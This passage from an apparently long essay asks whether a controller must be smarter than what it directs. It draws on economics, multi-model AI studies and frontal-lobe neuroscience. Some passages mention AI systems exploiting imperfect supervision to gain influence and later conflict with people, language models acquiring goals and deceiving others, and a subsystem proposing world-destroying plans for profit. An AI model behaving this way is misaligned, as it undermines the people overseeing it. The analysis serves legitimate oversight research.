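One reply in the discussion of the review was that ordinary principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and if this mattered much, economists would have had good reason to study it. This is a fair point about agents such as lawyers and plumbers, but it is weaker for agents much more capable than any economists have observed.

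Adding faked output to the bonus model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the engineer can also tamper with the log to fake *m* units of output, at a cost of *km*²/2. By the same reasoning as before, she fakes *b*/*k* units. The table compares three engineers, each of whom finds both real work and faking easier than the one before. It leaves out fixed pay and counts each unit of real work as worth 1 to the owner.

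| | *c* | *k* | Real work | Faked output | Owner's gain with *b* = 0.5 | Owner's gain with the best *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Engineer B | 0.025 | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Engineer C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 25 | 50 | −12.5 | 4.2 |

Engineer B fakes ten times as much as A, but the owner is still better off with B. Engineer C does the most real work but leaves the owner much worse off, because the owner pays for 50 units that don't exist. An owner who knew about the faking could cut C's bonus to a sixth and still come out ahead. So greater ability harms the owner only if it makes cheating easier much faster than it makes work easier, and it does the most damage when the owner doesn't know this. Hanson's twelve-year-old might do well with a clever manager if somebody else inspects the accounts.

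Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his worry didn't depend on agents cheating more than usual. He thought AI systems might collect ordinary gains from imperfect supervision, become influential as a result, and later come into conflict with people. The bonus model ends when the engineer is paid, so it leaves out this later influence and conflict.

### Goals that the controller can't express

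A similar problem can arise inside a single system. *Embedded Agency*, a 2018 series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it subsystem alignment. Suppose an agent wants to save the world and needs money, so it creates a subsystem whose only aim is to make money. The subsystem may then propose plans that look profitable but would destroy the world to make slightly more money.

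The agent could instead give the subsystem its full goal, but the subsystem would then have to understand that goal, which makes it harder to keep simple. The managers in Dayan and Hinton's system were designed to give only narrow orders. That was safe in a maze, where a sub-manager told to go north couldn't do much harm on the way. A capable subsystem with more options needs either a better statement of the goal or closer supervision.

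The controller may also lack the concepts to state its goal. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), Conitzer imagines people who are entirely devoted to ants, so that obedience is not in question, and asks what instructions would serve the ants well. Since we can't give examples of options that no person could think of, he uses seven short memoirs written by the ants' human devotees.

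In the first scenario, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, as the ants would want. When a disease kills the colonies, people do nothing, because the ants have no concept of infection and never asked for help with it. In the second, people have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies to kill the anteaters there. The ants couldn't have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

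Several obvious remedies fail in later memoirs. If people may only give the ants information, they can't explain the fungus that is killing the ants. If people may only take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away but can't use a fungicide. If people must leave the anthill unchanged but may do anything else, they end up filling other planets with laboratories that protect ants on Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that there is an answer, because ants that understood physics would be very different from ants.

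He concludes that directing such an intelligence well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. But he says many researchers may have a smaller gap in mind. If people could follow an AI's reasoning with enough time and help, they could still contribute usefully to its decisions.

The argument depends on how large the gap is, and it concerns concepts more than general ability. A shipowner who has never heard of scurvy can't tell the surgeon to prevent it, but can say "keep the crew healthy" and trust the surgeon to know what that includes. This works because they both mean much the same thing by "healthy". Byrnes's steering subsystem is closer to the ants' position. It can't express most of what a person ends up wanting, and a drive that natural selection fitted to one environment can misfire in another, as when a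 sweetener with no calories tastes as good as sugar.

### Managers and workers in a game

In AI systems made of several models, a language model now acts as the principal. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) that the worker models often have information their supervisor lacks. This does no harm while the workers share the supervisor's aims, but some evidence suggests that language models can acquire their own goals and deceive others in pursuing them.

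*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, June 2026) tested what a manager can do with workers who have an incentive to be selfish. Groups of five language models played a game for 20 rounds. In each round, every model received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally. A model got back only 0.32 of each token it gave, so it earned most by giving nothing. But if all five gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. In some groups, one model was the manager, which could see what each of the others gave and could spend tokens to punish or reward them. The prompt told the workers to maximise their own earnings.

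In six of the set-ups, a permanent manager from one family of models directed four workers from another. The table compares these with groups of five identical models that could talk but had no manager. "Cooperation" is how often models gave anything.

| Workers | Manager | Cooperation | Average tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 100% | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 3 | 100% | 19.9 |
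| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen Plus | 100% | 10.0 |
| Grok 3 | none | 95% | 19.0 |
| Grok 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Qwen Plus | none | 62% | 5.7 |
| Qwen Plus | Grok 3 | 95% | 19.0 |
| Qwen Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% | 18.4 |
| Qwen Plus | GPT-4o | 91.2% | 13.4 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers determine whether a group cooperates, and that the manager affects only how much they give. The first claim seems too strong. Qwen workers cooperated more than 90% of the time under all three non-Qwen managers but only 56% to 76% of the time under a Qwen manager, so the choice of manager apparently mattered a good deal for them. The researchers also say that a weak manager can't break good workers. But Claude workers gave only half as much under a Qwen manager as with no manager, and they count as fully cooperative only because giving one token counts the same as giving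 twenty.

Each pairing ran only twice, so small differences mean little. The study also didn't vary general ability, so it can't show whether a manager has to be more intelligent than its workers. It does suggest that being a good worker is different from being a good manager. In groups without a manager or any communication, GPT-4o gave something 99.7% of the time and Grok only 16%. But when Seyedin and colleagues ranked the six models they tested by how much groups earned with each as manager, Grok came second and GPT-4o fifth.

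The managers in these six pairings recorded no punishments or rewards. Any influence they had must have come from their messages, from what they gave themselves, or from the workers' knowledge that the managers could punish them. None of these obviously requires a manager to be more capable than its workers.

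## Sending hard cases upward and consulting experts

The strongest economic case for putting able people at the top of an organisation rests on one of a controller's jobs, handling exceptions.

### Management by exception

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a theory of why organisations have layers. Some problems come up often and others rarely, and learning to solve each kind takes time and effort. If every worker learned to solve them all, most would learn things they hardly ever used. It is more efficient for workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve some of the rarer ones and can use that knowledge on behalf of many workers. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews the theory and the economic research that builds on it.

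The theory gives a formula for the span of control. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a fraction *F* of all problems. A manager with *n* workers then receives *n*(1 − *F*) questions a day. If each question takes up a fraction *h* of the manager's day, the day is full when

*hn*(1 − *F*) = 1, so *n* = 1 ÷ (*h*(1 − *F*)).

With *h* = 0.1, a manager can answer ten questions a day. If the workers solve 80% of problems, each asks a question every five days on average, and the manager can support 50 workers. If they solve 90%, the manager can support 100.

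The formula also shows why the workers should learn the common problems. Suppose these make up 80% of the work, a rarer set makes up another 15%, and both sets take equally long to learn. If the workers learned the rare set and the manager learned the common one, the team's total knowledge would be the same. But each worker would pass on 85% of problems instead of 20%, and the manager could support only about 12 people instead of 50.

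The same reasoning applies to further layers of management. If the managers' knowledge raises the share of problems solved to 95%, a thousand workers need 20 managers, plus 5 senior managers to handle the remaining 5%.

All this assumes that workers can't easily tell who has the answer. A worker who knew which specialist a problem needed could go straight to that person instead of trying one layer after another. So an organisation with a good selector has less need for layers.

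### More knowledge or different knowledge

In the basic version of Garicano's model, everybody starts with the same ability. Managers learn to solve rare problems instead of common ones, so a manager might be unable to do a worker's job. Managers need to know different things from workers, but they don't have to be more intelligent.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg conclude instead that ability is worth more at the top when people vary in ability and the more able can solve everything the less able can. Suppose the manager whose 50 workers solve 80% of problems can solve 90%, so the team solves 45 problems a day. If she could solve 95%, the team would solve 2.5 more. If one worker improved by five percentage points instead, the manager would save 0.005 of a day, enough to support a quarter of another worker, which would add only about 0.2 of a problem. The manager's improvement is worth more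 than ten times as much because it applies to the whole team's hard cases.

The theory also predicts that the best workers will have the best managers, since a good worker asks only hard questions, which a mediocre manager couldn't answer. Because good workers ask less often, the best managers should also have the largest teams. Garicano and Thomas Hubbard found this pattern in American law firms. Faster communication strengthens this pattern. If each question takes half as long, a manager can support twice as many workers, so firms need fewer managers and the standard for becoming one rises.

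This is a strong argument for letting everyone consult the best problem-solver, but a weaker one for putting her in command. The manager in the theory only answers questions that workers choose to bring her. She doesn't set goals or judge finished work. The economist Harold Demsetz wrote in 1988 that "direction substitutes for education", meaning that people can act on knowledge they lack if someone who has it directs them. Advice can do the same without giving the expert authority, as when a patient follows a doctor's recommendations.

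The argument also holds only if people's knowledge can be ranked. *The Turing Valley* (2024) describes an economy where it can't be, because knowledge has many dimensions and each party can solve problems the other can't. By combining their knowledge, they may even solve problems that neither could solve alone. A ship's engineer and surgeon are an example of such a pair.

### A field test

If the theory is right, training workers should also help their managers, because the workers would bring them fewer questions. Espinosa and Stanton (2022) tested this in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, using a randomised training programme at a Colombian government agency. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, the study included 526 frontline workers and 129 managers, and about 12% of the frontline workers took a 120-hour course over 16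 weeks.

The trained workers produced more and asked their managers for help less often. The managers spent the time this saved on strategic tasks, and those with the closest links to trained workers gained the most. Espinosa and Stanton estimate that about 45% of the programme's benefits came through the managers. That estimate depends on their model of the hierarchy, but the fall in requests for help was measured directly.

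An earlier version of the study, *Worker Skills and Organizational Spillovers*, used email records to show that trained workers emailed their bosses less and that some of the more senior ones began helping untrained colleagues, which further reduced the managers' load. These senior workers became the extra layer that Garicano's theory predicts, though no one gave them authority over the people they helped. The experiment supports the theory's account of how questions use up managers' time. It didn't vary the managers' ability, so it can't show how able managers need to be.

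### AI as worker or as solver

The economists Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a two-layer hierarchy of workers and the "solvers" who answer their questions. In the model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve, and every copy of the AI has the same knowledge. Computing power is plentiful, so people's time is the scarce resource. Firms choose the most profitable arrangement.

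In one of their examples, the share of problems people can solve is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each question takes a solver half a day. Without AI, anyone who can solve more than about 76% of problems becomes a solver. AI's effect on this arrangement depends on the share of problems it can solve.

- An AI that can solve 42.5% of problems becomes a worker. The most knowledgeable people supervise it, about 3.5 copies each, and some people who used to be workers move up to become solvers.
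- An AI that can solve 85% takes both roles. It answers questions from the least knowledgeable people, and it does routine work for the most knowledgeable, who can now support about 13 copies each. Some people who used to be solvers go back to routine work.

So a more capable AI can push people down the hierarchy while the most knowledgeable people stay above the AI. No firm in the model places a solver over workers who know more. No firm uses AI in both layers either, because one copy can't solve a problem that an identical copy failed to solve.

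Both results follow from the model's assumptions, so neither is evidence against weak controllers. In the model, a solver's only job is to solve problems, and more knowledgeable solvers can do everything that less knowledgeable ones can. This leaves out a controller that knows less but has more information about the situation, or one that is simply good at choosing who does what.

Ide and Talamàs also consider an AI that can only give advice, because of technical limits or regulation. Total output is lower than with an AI that can also work alone. But if the advice-only AI knows enough to be worth consulting, the least knowledgeable people do better than they would with an AI that can work alone or with no AI, because it helps them without competing with them.

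### Formal and real authority

An adviser who gives no orders can still determine what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which introduced the distinction between the right to decide and effective control over decisions.

Suppose a shipowner and an engineer are considering several ways to refit a ship. Some would be ruinous, so anyone who hasn't studied the plans would rather leave the ship alone than pick one at random. The engineer studies them and proposes the one she likes best. If the owner has studied them too, he can choose for himself. Otherwise he can only accept her proposal or do without a refit, and he will accept if her interests are close enough to his, which gives her real authority over the refit even though he keeps formal authority.

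Say that the owner finds out enough to choose for himself 30% of the time, and the engineer does so 80% of the time. The owner's favourite refit is worth 1 to him. The engineer's favourite is also worth 1 to him 90% of the time, and otherwise nothing. If the owner keeps the right to decide, he can expect

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.804.

The engineer's proposal goes through in 56% of cases and the owner's own choice in only 30%. If he hands her the right to decide, and she takes his suggestion whenever she has no view of her own, he can expect

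0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

The owner loses a little by delegating because he can no longer overrule the engineer when he knows better. But she has less reason to study the plans if she expects him to overrule her, so delegating may lead her to study harder. If it raises her chance of being informed from 80% to more than 84%, he gains overall. When her favourite suits him only 70% of the time, she would have to be informed more than 98% of the time for him to gain. Delegating therefore helps the controller when it and the module have similar goals and the module's effort to find things out matters a lot.

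The outcome here depends on how well informed the boss is. A brilliant owner with no time to read the plans will approve the same proposals as a dull one. Greater ability can even be a disadvantage, because an owner who finds it easy to get informed will overrule the engineer more often, and the engineer will put less work into her proposals. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that a boss can avoid this by taking on many subordinates. This works roughly like a promise not to interfere, because a boss too busy to check their proposals can't easily overrule them.

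### A small model that consults a larger one

Some AI developers now put the less capable model in charge and let it consult a more capable one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) describes a design in which a smaller model, Sonnet or Haiku, runs the whole task and asks the larger Opus for help when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make. Opus reads the record of the task so far and sends back a plan, a correction or advice to stop. It uses no tools and never addresses the user.

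The company reports that Sonnet with an Opus adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. But some of the difference may not come from the advice. According to a footnote, Sonnet alone used a setting that lets it reason at length, while Sonnet with the adviser had that setting off and used a special prompt.

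The result for Haiku is more persuasive, because reasoning was off in both runs. On a web research test, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. The pair still scored well below Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task. All these figures are Anthropic's own and concern models it has since replaced.

Anthropic's current guidance, *Advisor tool*, recommends the design for long tasks where most steps are mechanical but a good plan is crucial. It is less suited to single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and to tasks where every step needs the stronger model. The benefit shrinks as the smaller model's ability approaches the adviser's. The system accepts only advisers at least as capable as the model they advise.

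The smaller model, Sonnet, is the controller in this design. It decides when to ask, takes every action and can reject the advice. The suggested prompt tells it to give advice "serious weight" but to depart from it if a step fails or the evidence contradicts a specific claim. If its own findings conflict with the advice, it should ask again rather than silently change course. Still, a model that asks because it is stuck has little basis for judging the advice, and will probably do what the adviser, Opus, proposes. Opus can therefore have real authority over the few most important decisions, even though Sonnet keeps formal authority over all of them.

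The people responsible for the system may not be able to see this happening. When the adviser is one of the newest Opus models, Anthropic gives developers the advice only in encrypted form. The smaller model can use it, but the developers can't read it.

### A small model that advises a larger one

The reverse arrangement, in which a small model advises a larger one, can also work. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models, including one with 7 billion parameters, to advise much larger ones. The adviser writes advice for each task, the other model uses it to produce an answer, and the adviser earns a reward based on the answer's score. To save money, they trained the advisers with cheap models and then paired them with expensive ones.

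In a test of calculating tax, the larger model, GPT-5.2, first attempted an answer and then revised it using the advice. Its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, or four or five more right answers in a test of only 25 cases. In a second test, Gemini 3 Pro fixed about as many software faults with the advice as without it, but needed an average of 26.3 steps per fault instead of 31.7.

The advisers had domain knowledge rather than greater general ability. They had learned from many scored attempts what tends to go wrong on one kind of task. Where the larger model already had that knowledge, the advice added little. In translating Kalamang, a language with very few written texts, a trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. The advisers helped much more with facts that no model could work out through intelligence alone. For example, an adviser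 could learn from the scores each user's unstated preference about how reviews should be written.

An adviser without this training could make the model it advised perform worse. On the tax test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. On the software test, an untrained adviser told to aim for efficiency made Gemini 2.5 Flash faster but cut the share of faults it fixed from 61.2% to 52.6%.

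The larger model in these tests had no choice about receiving advice, but it wrote the final answer and could ignore the adviser, so it had formal authority. The drop from 64.8% to 52.0% suggests that it gave up some real authority to an unreliable adviser. Aghion and Tirole's owner accepts proposals because he knows the engineer has studied the plans, but GPT-4.1 mini apparently couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

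### When the driver doesn't know it needs help

In Garicano's model, workers always detect when they have failed to solve a problem. Real workers and language models often don't, and a manager can't correct mistakes they don't report to her.

Suppose workers solve 80% of problems but notice only half of their failures. They then ask about 10% of problems instead of 20%, and with *h* = 0.1 a manager can support 100 of them instead of 50. The organisation looks more efficient, but every day ten of those hundred workers get something wrong without realising it. Unnecessary questions also take up the manager's time. If workers notice all their failures but also ask about another 10% of all problems, which they could have solved themselves, the manager can support only 33.

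*Act or Escalate?* (2026) sets out the driver's decision in terms of two costs, that of acting wrongly, *c*ₓ, and that of asking, *c*ₐ. If the driver has a probability *p* of being right and the expert always is, asking pays when

(1 − *p*)*c*ₓ > *c*ₐ.

If a mistake loses 100 points and asking a question loses 10, the driver should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. A driver that is 95% sure will go ahead because it expects to lose only 5 points. If it is actually right only 70% of the time, the expected loss is 30 points, three times the loss from asking. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a more general version, in which the extra loss depends on how well the driver's confidence matches its real chance of success. He concludes that improving this match matters more than making the selector smarter, and that the worst failures come when a model is "confidently wrong".

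A more capable controller won't necessarily know better when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* compares a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. How readily the models passed a decision to a person varied widely, even within a family, and the variation was unrelated to size.

People also ask for advice too rarely. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues (2020) encouraged workers to seek advice from a randomly chosen colleague in structured meetings. The workers' sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Paying pairs for their joint results, to make colleagues more willing to share what they knew, produced gains that soon faded. The useful knowledge was already available, and the workers mainly needed a push to ask for it.

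Reminding language models to consult an adviser helps only some of the time. Anthropic found that smaller models tend to consult the adviser too rarely on programming tasks. A reminder raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 points, but it had no measurable effect on Sonnet and made Opus slightly worse. On tasks where a model would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the model asked before it had learned enough for the advice to be useful.

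Designers can also take the decision away from the driver. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains a separate policy for when an agent should consult a stronger model, then freezes it for use. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) leaves the choice to the driver but lists signs of trouble, such as conflicting sources or repeated fruitless searches, and suggests asking at least once even if none appear. A captain's standing order to wake her whenever visibility falls below a mile works similarly, because the officer on watch can follow it by recognising fog, without having to judge his own limitations.

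The strictest rule Anthropic suggests for Haiku forbids it to change any file before consulting the adviser, however easy the task looks. A close variant raised Haiku's success rate on programming tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4.

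## Executive ability and intelligence in the human brain

Language models sometimes fail to consult an adviser even after a reminder. Some people with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, have similar trouble using their own abilities. They do well on problems an examiner gives them, but they can't organise a morning's shopping. Psychologists call the processes that organise and control the rest of thinking "executive function". These include planning, switching between tasks and holding back a habitual response. If these patients have lost executive function but kept their intelligence, then controlling well must take something other than intelligence.

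### Intelligent people with disordered lives

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known of these patients in 1985, under the initials EVR. He was a successful accountant with a happy marriage and two children, and, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a leader in his community. At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour, which left damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Afterwards he drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt in a risky business venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice in two years. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he could take two hours to choose a restaurant. He eventually had to move in with his parents.

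EVR's intelligence and memory were still above average. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he performed normally or better on nearly all standard tests of language, attention and even executive function.

Doctors tend to write up the patients who surprise them, so one case like this proves little. But studies of groups with similar damage have found similar problems. In an apartment-search task, patients took longer than healthy people and came up with fewer workable choices. Their preferences are also less consistent. They more often prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. EVR may therefore have lost something like the common currency that Redgrave and colleagues think a selector needs, though trouble comparing options wouldn't explain why patients also think of fewer of them.

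Tim Shallice, who had proposed the supervisory attentional system with Norman, looked for tests that were closer to a controller's everyday work. He and Paul Burgess studied three people with head injuries in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). One of their tests, the Six Elements task, has three simple jobs, each in two parts. *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes a version in which the jobs are naming pictures, doing sums and taking dictation. People have limited time and must follow a rule about switching, and their score is the number of parts they attempt without breaking the rules. The task is difficult because people have to switch between the parts, which are easy in themselves.

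In the other test, the Multiple Errands task, people go round a shopping area with a list of things to do. All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, typically because they spent too long on one item. On the errands, they were also inefficient and broke rules. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function, so the third is a less clear example.

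Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients couldn't revive an intention after a delay without a prompt in front of them, and a page of sums contains no prompt to go and name pictures.

This problem does not show up in an ordinary intelligence test, because the examiner chooses each task, explains it, and tells the person when to start and stop. The examiner is in effect the controller, so a high score reflects how well somebody thinks when another person does much of the organising.

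### What standard IQ tests miss

John Duncan, a psychologist in Cambridge, suspected instead that the patients had lost a good deal of intelligence and that the tests had failed to detect it.

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in mental ability, *g*, in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The tests that best predict how well people do on the others measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. In a typical item, people see a series of unfamiliar shapes and choose which comes next. Crystallised intelligence is what people have already learned, such as vocabulary, and it depends less on the frontal lobes than fluid intelligence does. People can still define familiar words after losing much of their ability to solve new problems. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the test clinicians used most, relied heavily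 on this kind of existing knowledge.

*Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) reports that frontal patients with superior Wechsler scores had impairments of 20 to 60 points in fluid intelligence. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115 on the usual scale, so even 20 points is a large loss. Burgess's involvement makes the result more persuasive, because he had helped to find the original mismatch between the patients' test scores and their behaviour.

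Daniel Tranel and colleagues, however, found that 80 people with prefrontal damage did no worse on a test of reasoning with patterns than 80 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* treats the question as controversial because the findings conflict. Perhaps only certain parts of the frontal lobes matter, in which case comparing everyone with frontal damage to everyone without it would obscure the difference.

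Researchers disagree about which areas of the brain, when damaged, cause a loss of fluid intelligence. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, by Woolgar, Parr, Duncan and colleagues, links the loss to particular areas of both the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes, which are further back. In brain scans, these areas become active during many kinds of demanding task. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, by Cipolotti, Ruffle, Shallice and colleagues (2022), instead found the loss mainly in people with damage to the right frontal lobe, and did not find that it depended on this wider network. Both papers found that frontal damage can reduce fluid intelligence, so a normal Wechsler score doesn't establish that a patient's intelligence is intact.

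### Rules that people remember but don't follow

Duncan also devised a task that produces a similar failure in the laboratory. Pairs of letters and digits appear on a screen in quick succession. The person has to read out only the letters on one side and switch sides when a certain cue appears. *Binet's Error* notes that strict checks ensure people have understood and remembered the instructions. Even so, some carry on as though there were no cue, which Duncan called goal neglect. He developed the task for frontal patients, but *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* points out that goal neglect also occurs in the general population.

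It is as if a ship's officer could repeat the captain's order to wake her in fog and could see the fog, but did not wake her.

Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, argue that whether people neglect a rule depends on the total complexity of the instructions rather than on how much they have to do at that moment. People given a longer set of rules are more likely to neglect one of them, even if they don't need all the rules at once. How well people cope with complex rules is also more closely related to their fluid intelligence than several traditional measures of working memory are.

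Duncan and colleagues propose that to do any task, a person has to assemble a "mental control program" from the instructions. Tests of fluid intelligence are hard partly because each problem requires a new program. If that's right, executive control and fluid intelligence overlap because assembling such programs is a large part of both.

### Comparing people with equal fluid intelligence

If Duncan is right, patients should do no worse on executive tests than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence, but if control is a separate ability, they should still do worse.

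*Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) first compared 44 patients with frontal damage with 33 healthy people. Both groups had an estimated original IQ of about 110, but the patients averaged 91 on a test of fluid intelligence, while the healthy group averaged 104. In a second experiment, 21 of the patients and 25 other healthy people took further tests.

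The table covers the eight tests on which the patients did significantly worse. In card sorting, people use feedback to discover whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and do so again when the rule changes. The gambling task has two decks that pay well but occasionally cause big losses, and two safer decks that pay better in the long run. In the tapping test, people have to tap once after the examiner taps once, and do nothing after two taps. In the sentence test, they complete a sentence with a word that doesn't fit. For the social blunders test, they read stories and decide whether somebody has said something hurtful without meaning to.

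| Test and score | Patients | Healthy people | Still significant at equal fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Naming words that begin with a given letter (words) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No |
| Gambling (safe minus risky choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | No |
| Tapping (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Completing sentences oddly (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
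| Hotel Task (seconds from ideal timing) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Social blunders (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

The Hotel Task derives from Shallice and Burgess's tests. People get 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as making up bills and sorting coins, none of which they have time to finish. They also have to press a button at two set times to open and close the garage doors. The ideal is to spend three minutes on each job, and the score is the total deviation from that in seconds. Somebody who spent the whole session on the bills would score 1,440.

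Roca and colleagues conclude that fluid intelligence entirely explains the patients' difficulties with the first three tests. That is a little too strong, since a difference can be real without being statistically significant. By a rough calculation from their published averages and correlations, the loss of fluid intelligence accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.9 extra errors in card sorting, but for only about 4.4 of the 8 missing words in the word test.

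*The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* gives another reason to doubt the result for the word test. Its frontal patients were 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people in fluid intelligence but 1.30 below in naming words. Even if naming words depended entirely on fluid intelligence as the test measured it, we would expect a gap of only 0.46. The patients with damage on the left did worst, so some of them may have had trouble finding words.

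We can't learn much about EVR from the gambling result either. Only three of the 21 patients in the second experiment had damage mainly in the region he lost. Schneider and Koenigs describe a much larger study, of 344 patients, in which poor gambling was most strongly associated with damage to that region, while poor executive function was associated with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

The other five tests provide the evidence for a separate executive ability, and the Hotel Task is the most convincing of them. Adjusting for an imperfect measure of intelligence always leaves some of its effect behind, so small remaining differences could be misleading. But Hotel Task scores correlated only 0.25 with fluid intelligence, and the patients' average error was nearly twice the healthy group's, so a loss of fluid intelligence is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

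Roca and colleagues noticed that people who scored lower on one of the five tests than their fluid intelligence predicted tended to do so on the others. Such low scores were more common in patients with damage at the very front of the right frontal lobe. They suggest that all five tests require people to switch from one point of view to another, as when somebody stops sorting coins to think about the time. Because they had only 21 patients, they rightly call such arguments little more than hints.

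So Duncan and Shallice both seem to be partly right. Much of what looks like a failure of control after frontal damage is a loss of fluid intelligence that the older tests missed, but that loss doesn't explain most of the difficulty patients have in dividing their time between simple tasks.

### One executive or several

So far "executive ability" has been treated as one thing, much as Baddeley's central executive was before he set out to list its functions. If executive ability is several abilities, some could depend on intelligence and others might not.

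In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues looked for separate abilities by giving 137 young adults nine tasks, three for each of three suspected functions. The functions were shifting (switching between tasks or rules), updating (replacing old items in working memory with new ones) and inhibition (holding back an automatic response). A statistical model with three distinct but related factors fitted the scores. Correlations between the factors ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, according to *Binet's Error*, so any two factors shared about 18% to 40% of their variation.

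*Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* reports that shifting and inhibition predicted performance on different tasks. People who were poor at shifting tended to keep using an old rule in card sorting. Those who were good at inhibition did better on a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs, where the obvious move is often wrong.

In 2006 Naomi Friedman, Miyake and colleagues compared the same three functions with intelligence. *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals* recounts that they found updating was related to fluid and crystallised intelligence, but inhibition and shifting were not. If the same held for ships' captains, an intelligent captain would probably be good at keeping track of changing reports but might be no better than anyone else at dropping a plan that had stopped working. But Friedman's result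 comes from ordinary variation among healthy people, and a brain injury may damage several functions at once.

Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander reached a similar view by studying patients who each had damage in one part of the frontal lobes, and argued that the evidence doesn't support a single, undifferentiated central executive. *Dynamics of Neuropsychological Symptoms during the Training of Executive Functions* describes the functions in Stuss's model. "Energization" is starting and sustaining a response, and patients who lose it are slow and can't stay focused. "Task setting" is establishing which response to make to each stimulus, and "monitoring" is checking how the task is going. Energization depends on the upper middle part of the frontal lobes, and the other two functions depend on the outer surface.

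On a ship, these would be getting the crew to work, giving them orders and noticing when something has gone wrong. Losing any one of the three would leave the ship badly run in a different way.

Roca and colleagues grouped their patients by the same kind of regions and found no significant differences between the groups on any test. Some groups had only two or three people in the second experiment, so this is weak evidence against Stuss and Alexander. The result does suggest that the common executive tests distinguish poorly between functions.

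*The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* says that many researchers treat Miyake's three functions as the "gold standard". But *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, a 2025 meta-analysis, still calls it a central debate whether executive function is one thing or several. The three functions do have something in common, and *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* discusses the proposal that it is the ability to keep a goal active and let it influence everything else one does. This ability sounds very much like what fails in goal neglect.

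Calling the brain's controller "it" may therefore be misleading, because a brain could have several controllers, each with a narrow job and none in charge of the others.

### A controller can fail without having been clever

EVR and the patients Shallice and Burgess studied could still see, speak, remember and calculate, but they couldn't use these abilities at the right time or for sensible ends. So a mind can fail badly at directing its modules while most of the modules work. This is good evidence that, at least in brains, directing the modules is a separate job.

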